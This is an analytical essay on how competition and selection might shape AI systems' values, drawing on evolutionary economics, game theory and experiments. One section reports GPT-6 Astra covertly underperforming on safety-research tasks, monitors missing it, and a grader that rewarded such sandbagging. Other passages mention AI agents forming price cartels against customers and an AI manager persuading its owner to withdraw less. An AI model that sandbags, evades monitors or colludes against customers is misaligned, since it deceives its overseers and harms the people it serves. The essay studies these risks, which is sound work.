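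Their results on restoring AI systems after shared faults are more encouraging about imperfect observers. If helping people reduces a system's growth by 10%, faults occur in 2% of generations and only people can restore the copies, some aligned behaviour survives as long as people judge the systems correctly more than about 86% of the time. Even if people always judge correctly, selection favours aligned behaviour only a fifth of the time.

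Lo and Zhao's model has an accuracy threshold because each action is either aligned or self-directed, and people misjudge self-directed actions at a fixed rate. A system therefore can't make a self-directed action harder to detect by making it slightly less selfish. By contrast, Ely and Szentes's machines can deviate by any amount, and the smallest deviations are the hardest to detect. A real purchasing agent is probably closer to Ely and Szentes's machines, because it can overspend by 1% as easily as by 50%.

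### Blind spots that every copy shares

Pooling records works only if the errors differ from machine to machine. If a test misses the same behaviour in every copy, averaging thousands of results gives a precise but wrong estimate.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when matching tasks were framed as work on AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions that first worried researchers, according to the company's account quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

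The model wasn't promoting itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI found no evidence of a strategic motive and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation. But the case shows that a monitor can repeatedly miss behavior that a comparison designed to detect it finds. Researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation between the matched tasks, so they could attribute the difference in results to the framing.

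The same report says that one of the automatic graders used in training tended, in certain tests, to rate covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader had caused the behaviour. Even so, a grader with this bias would be worse than a noisy signal, because it would reward the hidden trait rather than just fail to detect it.

Buyers could all make the same mistakes too, particularly if AI agents did the buying. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes by AI shoppers needn't distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But prices can stop reflecting what people want if the agents share a bias or a third party manipulates the agents. In Ely and Szentes's economy, if purchasing agents all slightly overrated machines that run the same software as they do, the price of self-promoters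 would stay high even if every signal were accurate.

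## Selection for patience, saving and risk-taking

Ely and Szentes's machines become more common by copying themselves, but preferences can also gain influence without copying. People who save more and invest better come to own more of the economy, and what the economy produces depends partly on what its owners want.

Suppose two owners earn the same return, but one keeps 99% of their wealth each year and the other keeps 97%. The ratio of the first fortune to the second grows by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.0206, every year. If the thriftier owner starts with 1% of their joint wealth, they own half after ln 99 / ln 1.0206, or about 225 years. The return doesn't affect this timing, because both owners earn it. With a return of 5%, the bigger spender still gets almost 2% richer every year, even as their share of the joint wealth shrinks.

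### Patience and accurate beliefs

When returns are uncertain, investors also differ in how well they judge the odds. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley restate a theorem they proved in 1992. If only one investor both saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and divides those savings among assets according to the true probabilities, that investor eventually owns everything. Someone behaves this way if they have accurate beliefs, enough patience and logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction.

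For example, suppose that each year two investors buy tickets that pay $1 if a fair coin lands heads and others that pay $1 if it lands tails. The accurate investor splits their savings equally between the two. The optimist believes heads has a 60% chance, so they put 60% of their savings into heads and 40% into tails. Both pay the same prices, so the optimist gains 20% on the accurate investor after heads (0.6/0.5) and loses 20% after tails (0.4/0.5). After one heads and one tails, the optimist is 4% behind, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

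Patience can make up for the error. If the optimist keeps 99% of their wealth each year and the accurate investor keeps 97%, the difference in saving multiplies the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate investor's by 1.0206² = 1.0417 over the same two years. This almost exactly cancels the effect of the error. An equally patient investor whose error was smaller than ten percentage points would end up with nearly all the wealth.

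Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two traits in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the weight an investor gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, p is the true probability of each outcome, and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any investor with a lower index than another eventually loses almost everything.

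The 1992 theorem doesn't guarantee that the richest investors are the best forecasters if nobody follows the winning rule. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that the richest are the best forecasters if everyone is equally patient and chooses how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that only patience and beliefs determine who survives when markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible outcome. For example, an investor who is sure that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time thinks a future with half heads and half tails is practically impossible. The investor therefore sells claims on that future cheaply and has to pay out when it arrives.

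### When good forecasters lose

In *Wealth Dynamics and a Bias Toward Momentum Trading*, LeBaron (2010) simulated a market of investors with logarithmic utility and found that wealth moved to those with the best forecasting rules. But LeBaron warned that selection for rational investors depends on many conditions.

Complete markets are one of these conditions. In an example by Blume and Easley, two investors can buy only one asset. One knows that the asset doubles their money each period, while the other thinks it triples their money. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the accurate investor has no way to bet against the optimist's belief. The accurate investor's share of their joint wealth falls from a half to under 3% by the tenth period. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that a false belief can spread because it makes people save more.

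The survival index also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. In a growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly investors tire of extra consumption. For example, an investor with logarithmic utility and a β of 0.99 is more patient than one whose β is 0.97 and whose satisfaction rises with the square root of consumption, but the second investor tires of extra consumption more slowly. By Blume and Easley's formula, the second investor ends up with nearly everything if the economy grows by 5% a year. An AI system with an open-ended desire for computing power might have the same advantage.

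### Average return and long-run growth

Risk-taking matters most when investors face fixed odds and can't trade their risks away. Suppose a bet on a fair coin returns three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails, and an investor bets the same share of their wealth every round.

| Share staked | Wealth after a win | Wealth after a loss | Average growth factor | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
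| 25% | × 1.5 | × 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.06 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 75% | × 2.5 | × 0.25 | 1.375 | 0.79 |
| 100% | × 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

About half the rounds are wins, so the long-run growth factor per round is the square root of the win factor times the loss factor. Staking everything each round gives the highest average wealth, but it eventually ruins the bettor with certainty. After 20 rounds, the average wealth of bettors who stake everything is 3,325 times what they started with, but about one bettor in a million holds all of it. Staking a quarter of wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth, and an investor who maximised expected logarithmic utility would choose that stake.

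This result also holds for a large group of reckless bettors. Some economists had argued that a lucky few could keep such a group rich. Blume and Easley reply that any finite group loses out if the betting goes on long enough. Of a million people who stake everything each round, about one is left after 20 rounds, and the chance that anyone is left after 30 is roughly one in a thousand.

A firm could avoid the problem by running many AI traders and pooling their winnings. If 1,000 traders each bet on a separate coin, and the firm split the winnings equally among them after each round, its wealth would grow by close to 50% a round even if every trader staked everything. Selection between firms could then favour reckless agents. But if all the traders ran on one model and made the same bet, a single loss would ruin the firm.

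### Patience and descendants

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied selection through offspring instead of wealth. In their model, the population grows to the largest size the environment can support. The people who remain follow the golden rule of saving, which gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain, and act as if they valued later generations as much as their own.

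Saving therefore has an upper limit in this model. In the example economy used earlier for Ely and Szentes's machines, the golden rule gives 100 machines, and a family that saved beyond that point would have less to live on. A firm or AI system with no use for consumption goods wouldn't face this limit.

Real people often save less than the model predicts. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that saving rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule. Sexual reproduction is one possible reason for impatience, since a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, put the resulting discount at a factor of two per generation, or about 2.3% a year for a 30-year generation. An exact copy inherits everything, so Hanson expected minds that reproduce without sex to be very patient. He also expected them to be averse to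 risk.

Shared dangers limit that patience. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that a family can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for an event that kills everyone. Something similar could apply to software. Suppose that each year, every copy of an AI system has a 10% chance of being deleted, and there is a 1% chance that the developer retires the whole model. A copy that cares only about itself has reason to discount next year by about 11%. If the owner replaces deleted copies, a copy that cares about its whole lineage would discount next year by only 1%.

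### Children or capital

In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a podcast from June 2026, Patel asked two economists what evolution would favour among firms that contain AI systems, if there were no catastrophe. Patel expected that firms that grow would become more common. Such firms would save more, have an insatiable demand for something like computing power, and have little interest in services that people value because a human provides them.

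Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, suggested that human evolution might instead strengthen the preference for services provided by humans, because people who dislike replacing human company with AI are more likely to find a partner and have children.

Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, thought saving would matter more. Two people who tire of machine-made goods equally quickly will save about the same amount, even if one also wants a human therapist. But someone who never tires of what capital can buy, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, will save more and eventually own most of the wealth. Having fewer children might not matter much if that person could live forever.

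Imas objected that hardly anyone wants wealth for its own sake. Past tycoons also wanted admiration, and some built libraries to get it. If capital became plentiful, its return would fall and the rich would have less reason to invest. But Imas had no answer to the possibility that a few people who do want wealth for its own sake would be enough. Trammell thought such people had always existed but hadn't taken over because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

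Wages make up about 60% of income today, according to Patel, so a group that has more children also earns more. If machines did nearly all the work, having more children would mostly divide the same inheritance into smaller parts, and the market would serve the preferences of the groups that saved more. But larger groups would still have more votes and could use them to tax the savers.

### Whose patience counts

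Trammell's savers own their wealth. When an AI system only manages someone else's wealth, the owner decides how much to withdraw, so selection can't favor the AI's patience in the same way. If the AI would plan for centuries but the owner takes out 3% a year, the firm grows like a fortune with 97% kept invested each year. The AI's forecasts and willingness to take risks still affect the firm's return, so selection can act on those traits before it acts on patience.

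The AI's patience matters once the AI influences payouts. A manager that persuaded its owner to take 1% a year instead of 3% would run a firm that grew about 2 percentage points faster each year, and in Dutta and Radner's model smaller payouts also help a firm survive. Such a manager might well be misaligned, if the owner would have preferred the money. But the firms of owners who replaced it would fall behind the firms of owners who kept it. The advantage would be smaller if firms could easily raise money from outside investors, because growth would then depend less on the profits they kept.

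Human managers may be less patient than either. Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Coming* notes that a failed five-year plan can wreck a career, while a fifty-year plan can support a comfortable career even if it later fails. One of its proposals is to free some organisations from tight human control and let competition select those that take a longer view. The post expresses some unease about creating powerful organisations that want different things from the people alive at the time.

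If AI systems could own assets outright, no human owner would set the payout, and the investor models would apply to them directly.

### Values and foresight as substitutes

An AI system can save without wanting growth for its own sake. In an online forum thread, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, the user ryan_greenblatt argued that competition need not erode an AI system's slight concern for people, because an agent that cares mostly about long-run power can do whatever it takes to stay competitive and still care slightly about people.

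Another participant replied that adaptive values and long-term strategic rationality are substitutes. An AI might do well because it happens to want things that make it grow, or equally well because it understands that growing now will let it get what it wants later. Competition removes systems with too little of both. This participant expected selection to act mainly on values at first, because early AI systems would probably be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. The sooner patient planners appeared, the less time selection would have to erode any concern AI systems had for people.

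In the saving example, an AI that spent an extra 2% of its wealth on people every year would fall behind, as the 97% owner does. If it postponed this spending, it would grow as fast as an AI whose only goal was growth. This argument resembles the strategy-stealing assumption that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy.

An AI that postpones spending still gives up growth when it finally spends. ryan_greenblatt accepts that if the competition never ends, all the survivors will eventually have to act much as if they cared only about long-run power. Patience can keep a value from disappearing, but people benefit only if the competition eases at some point.

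A critic in the same discussion objected that agents seeking long-run power often die out because short-term survival comes first. A good planner would anticipate this and meet its short-term needs too, but planning can't help an AI whose owner judges it on this quarter's profit and deletes it before its investments pay off.

### Taxes, heirs and slow rates

A flat wealth tax alone wouldn't stop the thrifty owner's share from rising, because it shrinks both fortunes by the same proportion. How the government uses the revenue matters more. If it taxed both owners at 1% a year and divided the revenue equally between them, the thrifty owner's share would settle at about 81% instead of approaching 100%. Patel and Trammell discussed a related scheme, in which the government would use a consumption tax to buy company shares and give them to everyone.

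A tax of about 2% a year on the thrifty owner alone would cancel the advantage. It would also be cancelled if governments seized the fortunes of one in 50 thrifty owners each year. Large fortunes attract attention, and one owned by an AI system would probably attract more.

Heirs can do as much damage. Over 30 years, the thrifty saver's fortune grows about 84% relative to the other one, so an heir who loses 46% of it cancels that gain. A company or AI system that doesn't die avoids this source of loss.

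Selection through wealth may also be too slow to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that the process is "excessively slow" at realistic settings when investors differ only in their beliefs. It also finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly mistaken beliefs dominate the market.

Higher returns could speed up selection for saving if people spend a share of their income rather than a share of their wealth. Suppose one owner saves 90% of their income and another saves 50%. With a return of 5%, the bigger saver needs about 238 years to go from 1% of their joint wealth to half. With a return of 30%, a figure Patel used in discussing rapid growth from AI, it takes about 46 years. Trammell cautioned that the return could vary greatly depending on how it was measured. If every robot could build many more within a year but the price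 of robots was collapsing, an investor might own far more robots and be able to buy only slightly more of anything else.

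## Whether honest and cooperative preferences survive

Patience benefits an agent in much the same way whoever else is in the market, but the benefit of honesty depends on whom the agent trades with. A seller who describes goods truthfully does well if buyers pay on time and badly if they don't.

Economists study such preferences with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. It assumes that agents act on their preferences, but that only their material payoffs, such as money, determine how common each type becomes. A preference for fairness can then spread if it makes the agents that have it richer, and agents that care only about money can end up with less money than others.

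### One game with three outcomes

The usual test of whether cooperative preferences survive is the prisoner's dilemma, which Harré's model of firm rules also uses. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate, which could mean delivering what they promised, or defect, which could mean cheating. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) illustrate the game with payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

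A selfish agent always defects. A conditional cooperator gets 3 units of extra satisfaction, but no extra money, when both agents cooperate. It therefore values mutual cooperation at 6 and defecting against a cooperator at 5, and it cooperates if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

Suppose 60% of agents are conditional cooperators who expect each other to cooperate. The table gives the average earnings of each type in three markets.

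| Market | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish agents earn |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden types, random partners | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Visible types, random partners | 2.2 | 1 |
| Hidden types, like tends to meet like | 2.4 | 2.2 |

When agents can't tell which partners are cooperative, a cooperator earns 3 from the 60% of partners who cooperate and nothing from the rest, while a selfish agent earns 5 and 1 respectively. Cooperators therefore become rarer. Once they make up less than half the market, they no longer expect their partners to cooperate, so they stop cooperating too. Everyone then earns the same payoff of 1, so selection stops, and the cooperative preference survives without affecting anyone's behavior.

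When types are visible, cooperators cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. They earn more than selfish agents however rare they are.

In the last row, each agent has a 50% chance of meeting its own type and otherwise meets someone at random. A cooperator's partner is then a cooperator 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a selfish agent. This matching is just enough to give cooperators the advantage at any market share.

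### Visibility and matching

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, extended the comparison of hidden and visible types to every possible preference. If agents can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, which in this game means mutual cooperation. If they can't, an outcome can be stable only if nobody could earn more by changing only their own action, which means mutual defection.

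They also found that even a very small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can make an inefficient outcome unstable. In a market where everyone defects, a few newcomers could cooperate when they recognise each other and defect otherwise. They would lose nothing in most encounters and gain in the rest.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden and changed who meets whom. They considered agents that value an action at

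(1 − k) × own payoff + k × own payoff if both agents acted this way

where k is the agent's degree of morality. With a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, so the agent cooperates if k is at least a half.

Alger and Weibull proved that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity. In the example, a cooperator has a 0.8 chance of meeting a cooperator and a selfish agent has a 0.3 chance, so the index is the difference, 0.5. Pure selfishness loses whenever the index is above zero and an agent's payoff depends on what its partner does. They thought both conditions were common, since people often deal with relatives, neighbours and others who learned their values from the same source.

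*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem and a way to repair it, but also shows that the result fails if agents randomise or settle into different roles. When agents can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Concern for others still survives, though not necessarily as Alger and Weibull's moral rule.

### What AI changes

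It could be easier to tell how an AI agent will behave than how a person will. The Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to publish an "Agent Card" listing its provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu point out that the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave. Even a partner who knows which model an agent runs on may not know the private instructions the agent's owner has given it.

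Programs can also make their cooperation depend on each other's code. In a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, players submit programs that can read the programs they face. A program could cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against anything else. If both players submit this program, each earns 3, and neither can gain by switching to another. The exact comparison would fail if the two programs differed by even a comma. Later work has replaced it with programs that simulate each other.

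Delegating decisions to an agent can work as a commitment even when others can't read the agent's code. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people handed their decisions to agents before a game began. They couldn't change course during the game, so they had less room to react emotionally to what others did. Owners who hire a manager with goals other than profit make a similar commitment, though for a different purpose.

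Imitation weakens the advantage of being honest. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience benefits its owner because others can partly detect it, but he also saw that selfish people would copy the signs. A language model can easily write like a scrupulous trader, so a buyer can learn very little from an honest tone. A long record of kept promises is harder to fake, but a firm can build up a good record on small orders and cheat on a large one, or drop a bad name and start again with the same agent. Records don't guarantee cooperation either. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, GPT-4o's agents had them and still became less generous.

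A large market share doesn't protect a cooperative model. If one model runs 40% of all agents and partners meet at random, its copies meet each other 40% of the time, but every other agent also meets those copies 40% of the time, so the index of assortativity is zero. The index rises only if copies deal with each other more often than outsiders deal with them, as they would inside a firm that used one model for most of its work.

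### How a moral AI could destroy its own market

Ao and Wu model what happens when people with hidden preferences can visibly commit to cooperating by choosing a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate. People can instead choose an unconstrained AI, which does whatever its user prefers. Both AIs are free, partners meet at random and only once, and each person sees which AI the other has chosen before acting. The AI needs no values of its own. Selection acts on the human users, whose preferences become more or less common according to their material payoffs.

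With the payoffs above, suppose 30% of people are conditional cooperators and the rest are selfish. Without the moral AI, the conditional cooperators expect defection, so everyone defects and earns 1. Someone who adopts the moral AI visibly can't cheat, so other conditional cooperators cooperate with them. The adopter then earns 6 instead of 1 from each meeting with a conditional cooperator, and 0 instead of 1 from each meeting with a selfish person. The first adopter gains on average because 5 × 0.3 is more than 1 × 0.7, and would gain whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population.

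Not all of them adopt it. As more do, fewer conditional cooperators are left whose behaviour a new adopter could change, until the next adopter would gain nothing. Selfish people never adopt it, because they would give up the chance to cheat.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Of whom use the moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
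| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When 30% of people are conditional cooperators and the rest are selfish, the moral AI makes both groups richer, but selfish people gain far more because they can cheat the AI's users. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls toward a sixth, adoption of the AI falls toward zero, and everyone returns to defecting. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 30%.

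At 20%, conditional cooperators earn slightly less than they would if the product didn't exist. Some still choose the product because they value mutual cooperation for more than the money.

Hendrycks expected constrained AI to lose because constraints rule out profitable actions. In Ao and Wu's model, users want the product to be constrained, but demand disappears because the product makes such users rarer.

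The result holds under small imperfections. If people can see their partner's AI only 80% of the time, adoption stops when conditional cooperators fall to about 21%, so more of them remain than with perfect visibility. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, adoption continues until they fall to about 15.5%. A constraint that occasionally fails is more attractive to buy, because others still trust it and its user sometimes avoids being cheated, so selection against conditional cooperators lasts longer.

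Letting people refuse a partner has a larger effect, because it allows an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns the same payoff of 3, so selection against conditional cooperators stops. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, and none favours conditional cooperators, so the right to refuse can stop their decline but cannot reverse it.

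This moral AI is weak because it cooperates even with people who are free to cheat. Suppose that, like Tennenholtz's programs, it cooperated only with partners who had made the same commitment. If conditional cooperators were 30% of the population and all used it, they would earn 1.6, while selfish people would earn 1. Selfish people would then want to use it too, and everyone would earn 3. The model is therefore a better argument against unconditional cooperation than against visible commitments.

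The market for a moral AI may decline slowly, because human preferences have to change. AI products change within months, so this market could disappear for other reasons long before its users did. Selection might act faster if the users were firms, since a firm whose partners kept cheating it could close within a few years.

### Can competition produce cooperative values?

In a December 2025 talk in San Diego, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition could itself create cooperative values. He was responding to a worry from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* that competition among many AI systems would eliminate every value that doesn't help them multiply.

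Millidge replied that human values came from this kind of competition. People who form a group can beat people who fight alone, so affection and loyalty helped those who had them. Anger helped too, because it made people punish cheats. Abstract ideals such as justice came later, as societies turned what kept cooperation going into rules they could teach. AI systems might invent similar rules for the same reasons, and they already understand the human ones because they learn from human writing.

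The argument holds only if the agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and have something to gain from each other. They must also meet repeatedly, communicate, and remember who cheated.

Repetition matters because it makes cooperation pay even for selfish agents. Suppose two of them play the prisoner's dilemma above and each stops cooperating for good once cheated. Cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while cooperating earns 3 each time. If the chance of another round is always d, cooperating is at least as good when

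3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. Agents that expect to meet again at least half the time can therefore cooperate without caring about each other at all.

Millidge argues that cooperative behaviour leads to cooperative values because agents have limited computation. Working out whether each theft would benefit them takes a lot of computation, so agents follow a general rule against stealing. An AI that could do the calculation every time wouldn't need the rule. It might still cooperate nearly always, but it would have no values in the sense moral philosophers use the word.

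AI systems could fail the other conditions too. One might become far more powerful than the rest. Two systems that each had a single goal, opposed to the other's, would have little to trade. AI systems might also merge, or read each other's internal states so well that cheating became impossible. Values that exist to prevent cheating would then lose their purpose.

One commenter on a transcript of Millidge's talk objected that caring about friendship for its own sake differs from having learned that friendly behaviour works. The commenter argued that people easily drop learned habits, as when they switch to a better appointment calendar, so an AI with only the habit of friendliness would betray its allies once betrayal served it better. This seems right, and an AI would need much less than unlimited computation to drop the habit, because ordinary people revise such habits all the time.

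The same commenter thought that copying would reduce the need for allies, because an AI that obtains more chips can run more copies of itself instead of finding partners with different aims. Others doubted that AI cooperation would include people. Humans cooperate with each other but have treated most other species badly, which suggests that cooperative values may extend only to those with similar power. One commenter noted that a world containing only companies would be a dead one, even though companies also keep agreements and protect their reputations.

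In a reply, someone who appears to be Millidge accepts much of this, writing that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but doesn't do so reliably, and that AI systems could cooperate with each other without cooperating with humans. The weaker claim that competition can produce goodness is still useful, because it rules out the assumption that competition always removes cooperative values.

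### Evidence from people

Human workplaces offer a partial test of whether cooperative preferences survive competition. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) tested whether competition between firms makes workers more trusting. The paper's theory is that firms with cooperative norms outcompete others, and that workers absorb these norms and apply them outside work.

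In a 2004 survey of 614 American workers, those in more competitive industries were more likely to say that most people can be trusted. The share who said so was about 1.9 percentage points higher for every 10-point increase in the share of sales made outside an industry's 50 largest firms (p = 0.011).

A correlation like this could have many causes, so Francois and colleagues also studied changes in US banking law. Starting in the 1970s, states began to admit banks from other states, at different dates. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust hardly changed for three years after a state's reform, then began to rise. The preferred estimate is that it rose by 1.6 percentage points a year, which is surprisingly large for a change in banking law. German workers also became more trusting when competition in their industry increased.

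In a laboratory experiment in France, groups of people chose how much to put into a shared pot. In the competitive version, a group received its share only if it had contributed at least as much as another group. Participants contributed more under competition and afterwards reported more trust in people generally.

The experiment supports the link between competition and trust, but it doesn't demonstrate selection. No group closed, and nobody copied a successful group. People contributed more because the rules made it more worthwhile to contribute, which is individual learning or adjustment. The survey results could have the same explanation, since they don't show that firms with trusting workers survived while others failed.

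Cooperation also depends on whether people compete within their group or against other groups. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a sharp rise in cooperation when groups competed, even though the researchers reshuffled the groups every round. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, people who competed against members of their own group became less trustworthy. These effects resemble the two terms of the Price equation, with competition between groups favouring cooperation and competition within them working against it.

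Most studies of competition and morality use a single experimental design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each.

The designs varied widely. In one, researchers measured cheating among people who earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, people also earned a £0.70 bonus if they reported more than a rival. In another design, the best of 25 people at positioning sliders on a screen won £10, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In a third, people received symbolic medals for their rank, and researchers measured whether they raised or lowered their group members' pay.

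Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). The average person under competition behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile without it. Four designs showed clear harm and one showed a clear benefit. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher showed no clear evidence of an effect.

The spread between designs was about twice as large as the average effect. Huber and colleagues calculate that one design picked at random would usually give a result between −0.48 and +0.31. Experiments with AI agents call for the same caution, because they often rely on a single simulated shop or auction.

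These results conflict with Francois and colleagues' less than they seem to. Huber and colleagues measured conduct such as cheating and giving, often while people competed as individuals, whereas Francois and colleagues measured trust while firms or groups competed. People in a firm can trust each other and still cheat its customers.

### Colleagues and outsiders

Selection between firms strongly favors AI agents that cooperate with their colleagues, because a firm whose agents sabotage each other wastes money. It does less to favor agents that treat outsiders fairly.

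Suppose 70% of an agent's dealings are with copies of itself in the same firm and 30% are with outsiders. Half of the outsiders always cheat. The other half cooperate, unless they can see that the agent has a record of cheating outsiders. With the same payoffs as before, the agent's average earnings are:

| The agent cooperates with | Outsiders can't see its record | Outsiders can see its record |
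|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Colleagues only | 3 | 2.4 |
| Nobody | 1.6 | 1 |

If an agent had to treat everyone alike, its frequent contact with copies of itself would favour cooperation. But an agent that can tell colleagues from outsiders can treat them differently. If records of past conduct aren't visible, its best policy is to be honest inside the firm and cheat everyone else. When records are visible, it does better by treating outsiders fairly, and it would earn 2.7 if it also recognised cheats and defended itself against them.

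Market experiments with people suggest that records matter. In *Competition Fosters Trust*, Huck, Ruchala and Tyran studied markets in which buyers learn a product's quality only after buying it. Anonymous sellers were untrustworthy. When buyers could identify sellers, the gains from trade quadrupled but still reached only a third of their maximum. Competition combined with a little information about sellers almost eliminated the trust problem.

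Such records could be cheaper to keep at firms staffed by AI, since software can log every promise and delivery. But the firm being judged may control the logs, so customers would need their own records or an auditor they trust.

Norms would also spread differently among AI agents. In Francois and colleagues' theory, workers carry trust from a cooperative firm into the rest of their lives. An AI agent carries nothing from one employer to the next unless someone copies its memory or instructions, or trains a model on its work. If the developer trains on that work, conduct learned in a few firms, including habits of cheating outsiders, could reach every customer of the next model.

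Cooperation between firms can also hurt outsiders. In Andon Labs' vending simulations, some AI agents joined price cartels with their rivals at their customers' expense. Such cartels could become more stable if sellers can inspect each other's pricing agents, because each seller could then see whether a rival plans to undercut it. Records of a firm's conduct protect customers only if those customers can buy elsewhere, and they do little for people who never trade with the firm, such as those living beside a noisy data centre.

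## Values that cost resources, and what could protect them

Honesty can earn a firm money when customers see its record, but many other things people value only cost money. A firm that gives its staff long holidays, or keeps a river clean when no law requires it, spends money that its rivals can invest. Competition could slowly remove such values even if no AI system did anything terrible.

### Labour, values and what they are for

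When a family hires a nurse for a grandmother, the nurse does the work, and the family directs it because they value the grandmother's comfort. Most people today influence the economy by working and spending what they earn. AI could separate that influence from work. If an AI system ran a bakery better than any baker could, the baker might still own the bakery and spend the profit as before.

People could therefore lose nearly every job to AI while their values still directed the economy. They will probably lose most jobs once machines can do almost everything more cheaply. Some customers will still want a human priest or therapist, but those customers will need an income to pay for one. The more important question is whether values that take resources to uphold can survive competition when AI systems do the work.

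Part of the cost of such values is the alignment tax, the competitive cost of making an AI pursue the intended goal. The rest is the cost of the goal itself. Suppose a firm spends 3% of its revenue on a clinic for its town, and another 1% making sure that its AI manager pursues this aim. Better alignment methods could eliminate the 1%, but the firm would still be spending 3% of its revenue on the clinic, which a rival without one could invest.

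### Races that everyone regrets and rivals that regret nothing

Suppose two mining firms are racing to claim deposits. A firm that digs fast claims more sites but ruins half the ore. If both dig fast, they claim the same number of sites as if both had dug slowly but get half as much ore. Neither firm wants this waste, but each may distrust the other too much to slow down. Anything that makes promises easier to check, such as programs that can read each other's code, would help them agree to dig slowly.

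Now suppose that one firm's AI manager values only the number of sites it controls. It doesn't care that digging fast wastes ore, so the other firm has little to offer it in exchange for slowing down. It would accept a limit only if the limit let it claim more sites in the long run. If the other firm slows down anyway to set an example, it loses sites to its rival. The other firm therefore has to waste ore too or find some way to stop its rival.

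Competition gradually pushes firms toward AI managers that want only growth, though hardly anyone would set out to build one. A firm that values expansion for its own sake slightly more than its rivals do will reinvest slightly more of its earnings.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

An agent whose values take resources to act on might avoid the competitive disadvantage by acting on them later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), named the optimistic version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can use for whatever they turn out to want. An AI that wants hospitals and an AI that wants paperclips would then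 compete in the same way and differ only in what they finally build.

The assumption only has to hold against rivals that actually exist. It is always possible to imagine values that would compete better than good ones, but real competitors may have handicaps of their own. Good values could still be at a disadvantage in several ways.

Moral constraints are the most obvious example of values that cost resources. A firm that won't lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying, so it loses sales wherever customers can't see its record. Competition can also reward the outcome an agent wants to prevent. For example, if the most profitable policy is to exhaust the staff, a firm that exists to give its staff good lives can't do so without giving up its purpose for as long as the competition lasts.

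People also need food, clean water and somewhere to live. A firm that looks after people has to protect all three in every dispute, and a rival can threaten them. A firm without dependants can take bigger risks and move to wherever electricity is cheapest.

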